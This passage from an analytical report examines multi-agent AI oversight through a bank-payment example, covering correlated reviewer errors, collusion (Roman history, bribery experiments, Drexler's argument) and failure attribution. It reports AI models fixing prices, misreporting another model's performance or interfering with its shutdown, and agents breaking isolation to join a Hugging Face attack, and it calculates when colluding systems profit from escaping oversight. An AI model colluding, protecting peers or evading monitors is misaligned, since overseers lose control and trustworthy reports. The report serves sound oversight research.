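Giving reviewers different information is much easier. The bank's case handler could read the client's emails while the payment reviewer saw only the account records and the proposed payment. An instruction an attacker hid in an email would then reach the reviewer only if the handler copied it into the request. But a reviewer who sees less may also judge less well. The information must also really come from different sources. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which programmers worked from specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three, so any misunderstanding of the problem could have entered each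 version.

The Colombian study recommends better models and "grounding", which means giving a model relevant documents to answer from. This could make every reviewer more accurate, but if they all receive the same document, they will also share any mistake in it.

Some checks need no AI model. Ordinary software can block a payment above a limit or to an unapproved account, and a persuasive email won't change the result. Such checks work only where someone can state the rule in advance. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the 200 automatic tests excluded nine programs that crashed or gave wrong answers, but 21 of the 48 programs that passed still had faults. AI agents now write much of the world's software, so the same model could write the rule and propose the payment that the rule is supposed to catch.

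People seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three AI models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, although on different questions. If this holds for oversight, the old argument that several officials will catch one another's mistakes applies better to people than to AI agents, and one human may add more to a panel than another model would. The human would have to form a judgement before seeing the models' recommendations, and would add almost nothing by approving nearly every request, as many users do.

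### When diversity brings in weaker reviewers

The most independent reviewer may also be the least competent. Condorcet's theorem assumes that all members are equally good, and without that assumption a larger group can do worse than a smaller one. Josef Chen tried all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models. On hard questions, a trio's majority was right 10 percentage points less often, on average, than its best member. On Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In the experiment with coding agents, none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first tests ever failed, so any three of them would have made a perfect panel without programs from other companies.

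Hossain and colleagues got mixed results when they added five weaker open judges to six frontier ones. The larger group was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On the first set of questions, its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a set about safety, the larger group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The frontier models were only slightly better than the open ones on that set, so adding the weaker judges did less to lower the group's accuracy.

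These results all come from majority votes, in which two weak members can overrule a strong one. A unanimity rule prevents this, but weak members then cause a different problem. Suppose two strong reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and share a judgement in 56% of cases, to match the correlation among the frontier judges. The company can add a third reviewer just like them, or a weaker one that is wrong 30% of the time but whose errors are independent of theirs.

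| Third reviewer | All three must approve: harmful passed | All three must approve: good blocked | Two of three must approve: harmful passed | Two of three must approve: good blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, shares the others' judgements | 5.6% | 17.5% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Weaker, independent | 1.8% | 39.8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

If two of the three approvals are enough, the weaker reviewer makes the panel let through more harmful actions and block more good ones. If all three must approve, the weaker reviewer cuts the number of harmful actions that get through by two thirds, but the panel blocks more than twice as many good ones. Blocking more good actions is less of a problem if a person can review whatever the weaker reviewer refuses.

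### Testing a panel

A company can estimate how often its reviewers fail together by planting harmful requests among the real ones and counting how many get past every reviewer. This is safer than relying on the average correlation between reviewers' votes. When Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness that only some judges shared, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the judges look more independent even though their majority decisions became less accurate.

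The results can also guide the choice of quorum. Li and Hai used half of their questions to choose how many approvals to require, and the other half to test that choice. Accounting for how serious each of the two kinds of mistake was reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Accounting for correlations as well brought the reduction to about 16%. Most of the gain therefore came from deciding which mistakes mattered more, which a company can do before measuring any correlation.

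Tests of this kind can't show that joint failures are extremely rare. If none of 130 planted requests gets past the whole panel, the true rate could still be 2% or 3%. To be reasonably confident that it is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 requests without a single joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that for software that lives depend on, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Planted requests also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and the people who write them may overlook the same dangers as the reviewers.

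## Collusion

In the earlier calculations, every reviewer tried to catch harmful actions, even if it sometimes failed. But a reviewer may instead help the agent it is supposed to check. Collusion is cooperation among holders of authority to defeat the checks they are meant to place on each other. Suppose the bank's payment reviewer approves a false invoice in return for a later favour from the case handler. Together they can do whatever a single agent with full access to payments could do, while the bank's records still show two approvals for every payment.

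Four cases test the definition.

Frequent agreement is poor evidence of collusion, because two good reviewers will agree on nearly everything. If both agents examine an invoice and find it genuine, the check has worked. Even a shared mistake isn't collusion if each agent would have made it whatever the other did. In collusion, the reviewer approves a false invoice only because it expects something from the handler.

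**Open bargaining.** The handler proposes $500 in compensation, the reviewer offers $300, and they settle on $400. This is not collusion, because the reviewer is still guarding against overpayment. It would be collusion if the reviewer accepted a sum it thought unjustified in return for the handler's support on another matter, even if they made the trade in public. Colluders usually hide their agreements, but one of the Roman pacts described below was a law.

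**Tacit price coordination.** Two petrol stations keep their prices high without communicating, because each expects the other to match any cut. Customers rely on competition to keep prices in check, and the stations defeat it by making their prices depend on each other's, so this counts as collusion in this report. Competition law is usually narrower. It punishes agreements to fix prices, but similar prices alone are generally not enough to prove an agreement.

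**One agent protecting another.** A reviewer may approve another agent's bad work so that the operator won't shut that agent down. If the other agent doesn't know about this and gives nothing in return, the reviewer is failing in its duty on its own, not cooperating. The operator still loses its check on the work, and the usual precaution of keeping the agents from talking wouldn't help, because the reviewer can do this without sending a message.

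### Hamilton's argument

Hamilton, in *The Federalist 70*, feared that several executives would quarrel, but he also feared that they would get on too well. His argument has five steps:

1. Dividing power among several people protects the public only if they would find it hard to combine.
2. An executive has to be small. Decisiveness, secrecy and speed all decline as its numbers grow, and the largest council anyone had suggested had about twelve members.
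3. An "artful leader" can easily unite so few people in a common enterprise.
4. Once united, they are more dangerous than any one of them would be, because each adds his own reputation and influence.
5. A person who holds power alone is "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected".

He concluded that having several executives is "rather dangerous than friendly to liberty".

Hamilton's remarks on Rome suggest how officials who share power can both quarrel and conspire. He was surprised that the consuls had not quarrelled more, and explained it partly by their class, since most were patricians, who needed to stand together against the common people. Officials combine where they share an interest and quarrel where they don't, so the public can get deadlock on questions that divide its rulers and collusion on questions where the rulers' shared interest differs from its own.

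This makes the third step too strong. The eight members of Yugoslavia's presidency were few enough to combine, but they wanted different things and couldn't. A small body can combine easily only if its members have something to gain from it.

The fourth step matters most for comparing one agent with two. If two agents must both approve a payment, by colluding they can steal exactly as much as one agent with full access could. Collusion cancels the benefit of the second agent but doesn't make the bank worse off than if it had never added one. Hamilton's claim that plurality is *more* dangerous holds only if the members add power that a single agent would lack, as Roman politicians did with their soldiers, money and followers. A payment reviewer adds no such power unless its operator has given it access to systems that the first agent can't reach.

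The fifth step could still make the bank worse off, because staff who closely check payments made by a single agent might stop checking once a second agent approves them. The bank can test for this by planting a few false payments and seeing whether anyone notices.

A large panel of AI agents need not be slow, because software can collect a thousand verdicts in seconds. Designers could in principle have a group that is too large to collude easily but still quick enough to act. However, the number of members who must collude depends on the quorum, so adding reviewers without raising the quorum makes collusion easier. If any two of 20 reviewers can approve a payment, a thief needs only two and has 190 pairs to choose from.

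### The decemvirs

Hamilton's example was the decemvirs, the ten men who governed Rome while they wrote down its laws. According to the traditional account, which may be partly legend, Rome elected a first board in 451 BC and a second for 450. While they served, there were no consuls or tribunes and citizens had no right of appeal, so only the other nine could restrain a decemvir.

Webb describes how members of the first board took turns holding the *fasces* and presiding, while the others heard legal cases and could still block the presiding member's actions. Ancient writers praised this board for its fairness, although Livy remarked that such harmony among rulers can be bad for everyone else.

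Appius Claudius won a second term and quickly gained influence over his new colleagues. They agreed not to block one another. In Dionysius's version, all ten would ratify whatever one of them approved. They also agreed to hold no more elections and to keep their offices for life. Each now had twelve attendants carrying the *fasces* with the axes in them, so 120 attendants crowded the Forum.

Each of the ten decemvirs gave up his veto over the others in exchange for freedom from theirs. The pact created no new powers, but it let each man do as he liked, so Romans had ten times as many people to fear as under a single ruler. Livy and Dionysius both say that Rome now had ten kings.

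When their year ended, the decemvirs stayed in office. In Livy's story, Appius used his own court to claim a young woman named Verginia as a slave, and her father killed her to keep her from him. The army and the common people withdrew from the city in protest, the decemvirs resigned, and Rome went back to electing consuls.

The second board fits Hamilton's argument well, with its small membership, artful leader and shared interest in staying in power. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the first board also had ten members and gave up almost the same legal powers. The first board had most of a law code to write and a schedule that passed power from member to member, while the second had little left to do and dropped the schedule.

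No Roman dictator made himself a permanent ruler before the office lapsed after 202 BC. This seems to support Hamilton's claim that a single ruler is safer, but the comparison isn't quite fair because those dictators had a six-month limit, and consuls and tribunes remained in office beside them.

### The two triumvirates

In about 60 BC Pompey, Crassus and Julius Caesar made a private pact that historians call the First Triumvirate. Pompey wanted land for his former soldiers and wanted the Senate to approve his arrangements in the eastern provinces. Crassus wanted better terms for the businessmen who had contracted to collect taxes in Asia. Caesar wanted the consulship and then a military command. According to Suetonius, they agreed that nothing should happen in politics that any of the three disliked.

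Caesar became consul for 59 BC, delivered what his partners wanted, and got five years in command of Gaul. His fellow consul, Bibulus, opposed him and had a full veto. A crowd drove Bibulus out of the Forum and broke his *fasces*, after which he stayed at home for most of the year and announced bad omens. Since a consul had to be present to use his veto, he could not block Caesar from there. Caesar did not need to win over the colleague who was supposed to check him, because he had allies outside the office.

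The three renewed their pact in 56 BC. Pompey and Crassus became consuls again and received commands of their own, and Caesar got five more years in Gaul. Then the ties between them broke. Julia, Caesar's daughter and Pompey's wife, died in 54 BC. Crassus died the next year in a war against Parthia, and by 49 BC Pompey and Caesar were fighting a civil war.

The Second Triumvirate was a public office, created in 43 BC by a law that gave Mark Antony, Lepidus and Caesar's heir Octavian almost unlimited power for five years. They divided the western provinces and published lists of people whom anyone could kill for a reward. Plutarch says they bargained over the names. Octavian gave up Cicero, whom Antony hated, while Antony put his own uncle on the list and Lepidus his own brother. Cicero was killed, but the uncle and the brother survived. The three extended their powers for another five years,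 but Octavian forced Lepidus out in 36 BC, defeated Antony at Actium in 31 BC, and then ruled alone until his death.

Both triumvirates support Hamilton's fourth step better than the decemvirs do. Pompey had veterans, Crassus had money and Caesar had office, and together they did what none of them could have done alone. The pacts also show that collusion among rivals can be unstable. No court would enforce the first pact, and each partner's gains made him more dangerous to the others. But by the time the partners fell out, the institutions they had pushed aside were too weak to recover, so relying on colluders to betray one another would be a mistake.

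### Bribing two officials

Many governments and companies require two people to approve a decision, a rule known as the four-eyes principle. It is supposed to make bribery harder, because a briber has to bribe both people. Economists have tested it with games played for money.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) reports an experiment in which 192 people in Munich played a bribery game described in neutral language. A briber could offer up to 12 units of money, which the experimenters tripled. An official could reject the offer, or keep the money and then decide whether to do the briber a favour. The favour gave the briber 16 units, cost the official 4, and took 24 from the public, represented by other players or a charity. The same people played together for ten rounds.

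In some groups, two officials had to decide together. If they disagreed twice, they could chat by text for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block a corrupt one.

A corrupt deal succeeded 25% of the time with one official. If two officials had each cooperated independently at that rate, both would have cooperated about 6% of the time. Instead, deals with two officials succeeded 47% of the time when each received as much as a single official would have, and 42% of the time when they split the bribe.

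Schikora's explanation is that a corrupt deal depends on trust. A briber can't sue an official who takes the money and does nothing, so an official who thinks only of the current round will do that. Pairs of officials seem to have been better than individuals at seeing that a reliable official attracts more bribes later. When a briber offered more than 5 units, pairs were more likely to complete the deal.

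Other experiments suggest that communication is important. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) describes an experiment by Frank and colleagues in China and Germany, in which groups of three took both roles and could talk. Requiring them to agree did not reduce corruption there either. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch instead required two potential bribers, who could not communicate, to agree before offering a bribe. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribery when they played repeatedly.

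Those experiments differ in several ways, so Horten tested communication directly, with 177 participants at the University of Passau. It was a student project that rewarded participants with snacks, so it deserves less weight than the others, but its results are easy to interpret. A bribe counted only if both officials accepted it. Without a chat, each official accepted about half the bribes and both accepted 25%, as expected if they decided independently. With a 30-second chat, individual officials were hardly more willing to accept (52%), but both accepted 41% of the time. They also both refused more often, 38% of the time instead of 25%. The chat raised the correlation coefficient introduced earlier from 0 to about 0.58.

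So the chat mainly made the officials' decisions more alike, which was enough to weaken a rule that depended on both of them. A bank whose reviewers discuss each payment before voting may have the same problem, even if the discussion makes none of them less honest.

### Lying together

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied pairs with no briber involved. One person privately rolled a die and reported the number. The partner saw the report, then privately rolled a die and reported the result. If the two reported numbers matched, each player earned that number of euros; otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time, but the 20 pairs in the main experiment reported matches 81.5% of the time. People who played both roles alone reported matches 55% of the time.

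The experimenters in this game paid only when two reports agreed, much as the bank pays only after two approvals. The rule offered no protection because both players profited from a match. This was not strictly collusion, since nobody in the game had the job of checking anyone else.

Partners encouraged each other. In five of the 20 pairs, the first player claimed to have rolled a six every time, and the second player always reported a match. In the other 15 pairs, only five second players did.

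When only the second player earned a fixed €1 per round, reported matches fell to about 41% and the cost to the experimenters fell from €8.56 a round to €2.80. Giving the fixed payment to the first player instead had nearly the same effect, although that player couldn't produce a match without the other.

*Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that a replication by Wouda and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 10,923 people in 21 kinds of task. People lied more when their partners lied, in later rounds, and when no third party suffered. In one task, which is closer to an overseer's job, the second player checks whether the first reported a die roll honestly. The first player can offer money before the check, and the second receives it only by approving the report.

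Similarity between partners may also affect collusion. Irlenbusch, Mussweiler and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity increases collaborative cheating*, found that feeling similar to a partner tended to increase cheating when the situation drew attention to the partner, and to reduce it when attention was on the people the cheating would hurt.

These experiments probably exaggerate how easily people collude at work. The experimenters assigned each participant a partner, and few participants risked punishment. A dishonest bank clerk who needs a second signature has to find a willing colleague, and risks asking an honest one who reports the request. That risk is a large part of why the four-eyes principle is useful. An AI agent doesn't face it if a refusal has no consequences, because the agent can ask each reviewer in turn until one agrees.

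The result about flat pay may carry over more directly. If a developer trains the case handler and the reviewer on how many claims they settle together, the two agents have the same incentives as the pairs who reported 81.5%. If the reviewer's training depends only on whether its verdicts were correct, the reviewer gains nothing from helping the handler. But the developer then has to know which verdicts were correct, which is easy for planted invoices and much harder for judgements about whether software is safe.

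### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

Some AI researchers have dismissed using AI systems to check one another because they expect sufficiently capable systems to all collude against people. In 2022 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that such systems wouldn't necessarily all collude, and he restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

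Drexler attacks the claim that highly capable systems will collude however people arrange them. Because this claim is universal, he only has to show that some workable arrangements prevent collusion, and examples of other arrangements that fail don't refute his argument. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that a designer could choose. The last column shows how they apply to the bank.

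| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems need to take part | Many need to take part | Payments need several approvals |
| The plot survives if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Any reviewer can stop a payment |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They differ, or have opposed aims | Developers train some models to propose payments and others to find faults |
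| They can communicate freely | They have only a few narrow channels | Reviewers see the request but not each other |
| They deal repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little | A reviewer keeps no memory between payments |
| They all know the situation | They lack important facts about it | A reviewer isn't told which model made the request |

Drexler adds that engineers have other good reasons to build this way. Competing proposals and independent critics improve answers, and a system that keeps no memory gives more consistent results. If he is right, a group of systems could be trustworthy even though nobody fully trusts any of its members.

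A simple calculation shows why he emphasizes the number of critics. Suppose a plot fails if any critic exposes it, and each critic independently keeps quiet 90% of the time. The plot then survives 90% of the time with one critic, 12% (0.9²⁰) with 20, and 0.5% with 50. The argument is much weaker for a single case handler and a single reviewer, because only the reviewer has to go along.

The conditions also have drawbacks. A reviewer with no memory can't notice that the same supplier has sent ten unusual invoices. A rule that lets any reviewer stop a payment gives power to the most obstructive or most easily fooled reviewer.

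### Objections and replies

**Shared training.** Drexler's argument requires systems that differ, but today's leading models were trained on much the same texts and make many of the same mistakes. If the critics in the calculation all act alike in 30% of cases, the plot survives 36% of the time with 20 critics and still survives 27% of the time with 50. Copies of one model are the extreme case, because whatever leads one to keep quiet will usually lead the others to do the same.

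Drexler accepts this for copies and says that designers must sometimes count them all as one source of information. For different models, he replies that they can share errors without sharing aims. A model trained to find faults in another's work has a different task, even if both learned from the same web pages. This is a fair point about motive, but a critic still can't expose a plot it can't recognise.

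**Common interests.** Systems don't need the same aims to gain from cooperating. Suppose two systems each value complete control of some resource at 1 and anything else at 0. If they defeat their operator together and then toss a coin for the resource, each can expect 0.5. If one exposes the plot and the operator shuts both down, each gets 0. They will therefore cooperate even though their aims are incompatible. Only a pair with exactly opposed aims would have nothing to gain from cooperating, and developers don't know how to give a model aims that precise.

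The operator can discourage collusion by rewarding the system that exposes the plot. Suppose 20 systems have to collude, each would get a twentieth of the prize, and each of the other 19 keeps quiet 90% of the time. A member that also keeps quiet then has a 13.5% chance of seeing the plot survive, so it can expect less than 0.7% of the prize. Any larger reward makes exposure the better choice, provided the systems believe that the operator will keep the promise. But some prizes don't have to be divided. If all 20 systems would benefit fully from escaping oversight, each can expect 13.5% of the prize's value, and the reward has to be 20 times as large.

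Another reply is that people can join coalitions too. If some systems have aims that partly match ours, they have more to gain by siding with us than with the others. This seems reasonable while people still have something to offer, but it is less comforting if the systems are so much more capable that human support makes no difference to who wins.

Very capable systems might collude without exchanging any messages if each works out that others like it face the same choice and will probably choose as it does. Blocking their communication wouldn't prevent this. The 90% figures in the calculation would then be wrong, because the systems' decisions would no longer be independent.

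Drexler answers that a plot usually takes more than willingness, because the systems must also agree on what to do and when. Two copies can predict that both would help, but neither can deduce a fact that only the other has seen. Without a clock or a memory, they can't time their actions. A system that answers isolated questions may not be able to tell a real case from a test, so it risks revealing its intent during a test.

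This is a good answer for collusion that needs planning, but it is less convincing when the collusive choice is obvious. Reviewers can all approve everything without a plan or any communication.

Whether Drexler's argument helps in practice depends mostly on whether companies build the question-answering systems he had in mind. Companies now sell agents that work for hours, remember what they have done, and use the internet, because customers find these agents most useful. They meet several of the conditions in the left-hand column of the table, and Drexler's argument does not rule out collusion among them.

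### What AI systems have done

The longest series of experiments is on pricing. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs exchanged no messages, and nobody had told them to collude, but they learned to charge more than competing firms would. If one cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This meets the test for collusion given earlier, because each program's high price depended on the other's.

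Those programs needed long trial and error. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later had language models set the prices, which quickly rose to high levels. Apparently harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. An operator could therefore cause collusion without intending to, or reduce it by rewriting a sentence.

In these experiments the models could only watch each other's prices. When they can write to competitors, they may propose a cartel. In early 2026 the company Andon Labs had AI agents run competing vending machines in a simulation, with instructions to make as much money as possible. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices. This is good evidence that a model can organise a cartel, but weaker evidence of how often one would do so in a real business, because the agents had no customers to protect and may have realised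 that the market was a simulation.

In all these cases the experimenters had given the models a shared interest in profit. Models sometimes help each other without such a reason. In 2026 Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues gave leading models ordinary tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another model. Some of the models misreported the other's performance or interfered with the shutdown, although nobody had asked them to protect it. They did so more for a model they had cooperated with before, but also for some that had been uncooperative. Under the definition used here this is protection rather than collusion, since the other model did nothing in return. It still counts against Drexler's idea of using models as critics, because one model might spare another without any agreement between them.

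It isn't clear why the models did this. They may have been imitating the loyalty in stories and other human writing, which they could do without any lasting aim. Models showed milder favouritism in the experiments described earlier, where they sided with models from their own family or gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes. Hiding the models' names may not prevent this favouritism, since a reviewer might still recognise another model's style.

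The largest known case of unauthorised cooperation among agents is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how an evaluation would score them.

This was not collusion in the strict sense, because nobody had appointed these agents to check one another, but it bears on two of the conditions that were supposed to make collusion hard. There were far more agents than in any executive Hamilton could have imagined, but they still combined, probably because they were doing similar work and wanted the same information. The attack also didn't need everyone, and it went ahead even though hundreds of agents that had communicated stayed out of it. A large group can act as a check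 only if those who stay out can stop the rest, or at least alert a person who can.

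## Accountability

Alerting a person helps only if that person can find out what went wrong and fix it. Accountability means that outsiders can find out who caused an outcome and can correct, remove or punish that party. Suppose the bank pays a false invoice. Its managers first need to know which agent's mistake let the payment through. Then they need to know why, because an agent that misread a date needs a different repair from one that followed instructions hidden in an email. Finally, they have to retrain the agent, restrict it or take it out of service. They may succeed at one stage and fail at the next. For example, they may know which agent approved the payment but not why, or understand the flaw but depend on another company to fix it.

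### Hamilton on concealed faults

Hamilton thought one of the strongest objections to a plural executive was that it tends to "conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". He wrote that officials can be held responsible through censure or punishment, and he considered censure more important because officials lose the public's trust far more often than they break the law. Officials who share an office can blame each other, and each can offer an excuse, such as having been outvoted in council. Few citizens will take the trouble to investigate, and colluding officials can easily muddle the evidence.

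His example was New York, where the governor needed a council's agreement to appoint officials. Some appointments were so bad that all parties condemned them. The governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public could not tell whose influence had been decisive.

Hamilton thought that public opinion restrains officials less when they share authority, because people don't know whom to blame and because any blame is divided among several officials. Better records can help with the first problem but not the second.

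Hamilton made an exception for Britain, where the king was legally beyond blame, and thought it wise to give him a council that would answer for its advice. AI agents are also beyond blame, though for practical rather than constitutional reasons. Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions therefore creates someone to hold responsible where there might have been nobody, but requiring a second agent's approval does not.

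### Colleagues as witnesses

Colleagues who share an office can also expose one another, since each sees much of what happens in it and may gain from revealing a rival's misconduct. If the members' votes are public, outsiders can judge each member separately. In May 1991, for example, newspapers could report which of the eight members of Yugoslavia's presidency had blocked Mesić by voting against him and which by abstaining.

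The voting rule affects how much evidence there is of who approved a decision. A veto-holder can consent by staying silent. When the Roman censor Piso let his colleague's expulsions stand, for example, he left no record of whether he approved of them. A rule of concurrence, such as Clodius's law, requires every participant to do something that others can later examine.

Hamilton accepted part of this reply. In *The Federalist 77*, a few weeks later, he defended the plan for the president to nominate officials and the Senate to confirm them. He argued that the president alone would take the blame for a bad nomination, and the Senate for rejecting a good one. If a bad appointment went through, both would share the disgrace, in different degrees. New York's constitution had left it unclear whether only the governor could nominate, and later governors and councils fought over the question. Part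 of the trouble in New York thus came from a vague division of duties, which a designer can avoid.

Recorded votes show how members voted, though, but not who persuaded whom, which was what New Yorkers wanted to know. Colleagues who collude, as the decemvirs did, are useless as witnesses. Some bodies, such as Switzerland's Federal Council, also choose not to separate their members' responsibility and defend their decisions jointly.

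### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a more general difficulty, the "problem of many hands", in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. People often respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to examine what each person did.

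*Designing Responsibility* (2017) uses two tests. A person is responsible for an outcome if their action or failure to act helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. For example, an executive who rewards staff for finishing quickly should expect some of them to neglect safety, even without knowing who will or how.

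The usual test of causation asks whether the outcome would have happened without the person's action. This gives a strange result when a panel approves something by more votes than it needs. Suppose three reviewers all approve a harmful payment under a two-of-three rule. If any one of them had refused, the payment would still have gone out, so by this test none of them caused it, and each can say the other two would have let it through anyway.

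Thompson objects that if this excuse works for one reviewer, it works for all of them, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore also counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had the others not been enough on their own. If reviewer C had refused, the payment would have needed both A's approval and B's, so A and B helped cause it, and the same reasoning applies to C. This complication doesn't arise under a unanimity rule, because any one refusal would have stopped the payment. Unanimity therefore makes responsibility clearer, but it also blocks more good payments.

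Even after investigators identify everyone at fault, the harm may be out of proportion to what those people did. Thompson's example is a large oil spill. A drilling team may have skipped a precaution and managers may have pressed for speed, but the damage far exceeds anything either could reasonably answer for. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases. The disagreement matters less for a payment that needs two approvals, because the bank can record both.

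Thompson's remedy is to make particular people responsible for the design of an organisation. They would look for faulty procedures and correct them or recommend changes, and others would know whom to blame if they neglected this job. They need to be independent of the people they oversee, but they need inside knowledge, which often comes from working closely with those people. Thompson admits the irony that his solution adds more hands, though with more precisely defined duties.

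### Which agent caused the failure?

Reid and colleagues describe three ways the search for a cause can fail when several AI agents are involved. The records may be incomplete. The records may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to recognise in them. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable, and then investigators can attribute the harm only to the whole group.

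Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams of agents that were trying to answer questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm had assembled most of the teams, and people had designed one by hand. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each failure, choosing the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

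Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o search the logs for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent responsible, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for finding the decisive step, but with only 14.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and on the longest, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

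Newer models do better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 on the same dataset in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. In their method, one agent draws a graph showing which earlier steps each step relied on. A second agent follows the graph backwards from a suspect step and moves the blame to an earlier step only if it can confirm the link in the log.

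Mengzhuo Chen, Junjie Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, looked at the quality of the logs instead. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. They judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When were impossible to attribute reliably without these. They compiled TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 new failures with full records.

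| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all teams | GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, generated teams | Claude Opus 5 reads the whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| Who&When, generated teams | Claude Opus 5 builds and follows a graph | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | Claude Opus 5 reads the whole log | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built team | Claude Opus 5 builds and follows a graph | 63.8% | 29.3% |
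| TraceElephant | An agent searches the outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant | An agent searches the full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. In the TraceElephant tests, the investigating model had the correct answer to the question the agents had failed. Without that answer, accuracy on the full records fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. The generated teams had logs of at most ten steps, so random guessing found the right step 19% of the time, compared with 4% for the hand-built team. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can score well partly by guessing where in a log the labelled mistakes usually occur.

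The way researchers now choose their tests gives Hamilton some support. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out single-agent failures because models already attribute nearly all of them correctly. That accuracy is partly trivial, since nobody has to work out which agent was responsible when there is only one.

Researchers have also built a much larger dataset, Who&When Pro, by inserting one error into each of thousands of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the researchers therefore know the cause of each failure in advance. But the method leaves out failures that come from several contributions at once, which are the kind that troubled Thompson.

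### Disagreement about which mistake counts

The low scores partly reflect a disagreement about whom to blame. If the bank's case handler requests a bad payment and the reviewer approves it, correcting either agent's mistake would stop the payment. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the handler is to blame because its mistake came first. Mengzhuo Chen and colleagues blame the reviewer, because the handler's mistake was still recoverable until the reviewer failed in its job of checking it. The two rules give different answers from the same log, and a better model could not settle which is right.

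*DCFA* (2026) adds a rule for failures that no single correction would have prevented, which is to choose the correction that would have reduced the failure most. The rule doesn't help when three reviewers have approved a payment that needed two approvals, because correcting only one of them would have changed nothing. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes listing several plausible explanations instead of choosing one. This is more useful to engineers, who can repair every agent implicated, than to a court that has to decide how much each company should pay.

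Knowing which agent fails most often may also be enough for repairs. Zhang and colleagues' three methods were often wrong about individual cases, but all of them correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built team.

### Logs and reasons

A complete log would have answered many of Hamilton's complaints about New York. It could have shown who nominated an official and who agreed, so no member could have falsely claimed to have opposed the appointment. But the public also wanted to know why the governor and council had chosen such people, and a log of actions may not show that.

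In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested which parts of a log are needed to trace a failure to its origin. They created 216 faulty runs of simulated office software, in which one component selected the wrong record and later components processed that record correctly. They then had five frontier models look for where the mistake began. With full logs, the models were right between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. With only the fields that fit two common monitoring standards, they still noticed nearly every failure but found its origin at most 0.5% of the time. When the log omitted what each component had chosen, no model found the origin of any failure.

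Some of Zhu and Pu's logs fitted two origins equally well, so the only correct answer was that the origin couldn't be determined. Two of the five models named a single origin every time, even when told to check whether the evidence was sufficient. Investigators who rely on such a model may get a confident accusation that the log doesn't support. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly points out that even a complete record can be given the wrong explanation.

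The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much investigators can learn from good records. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and described the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Few historians of a conspiracy have had such detailed evidence. The researchers identified the agent that had set up the main message board after getting stuck on an impossible task, and found that one later agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

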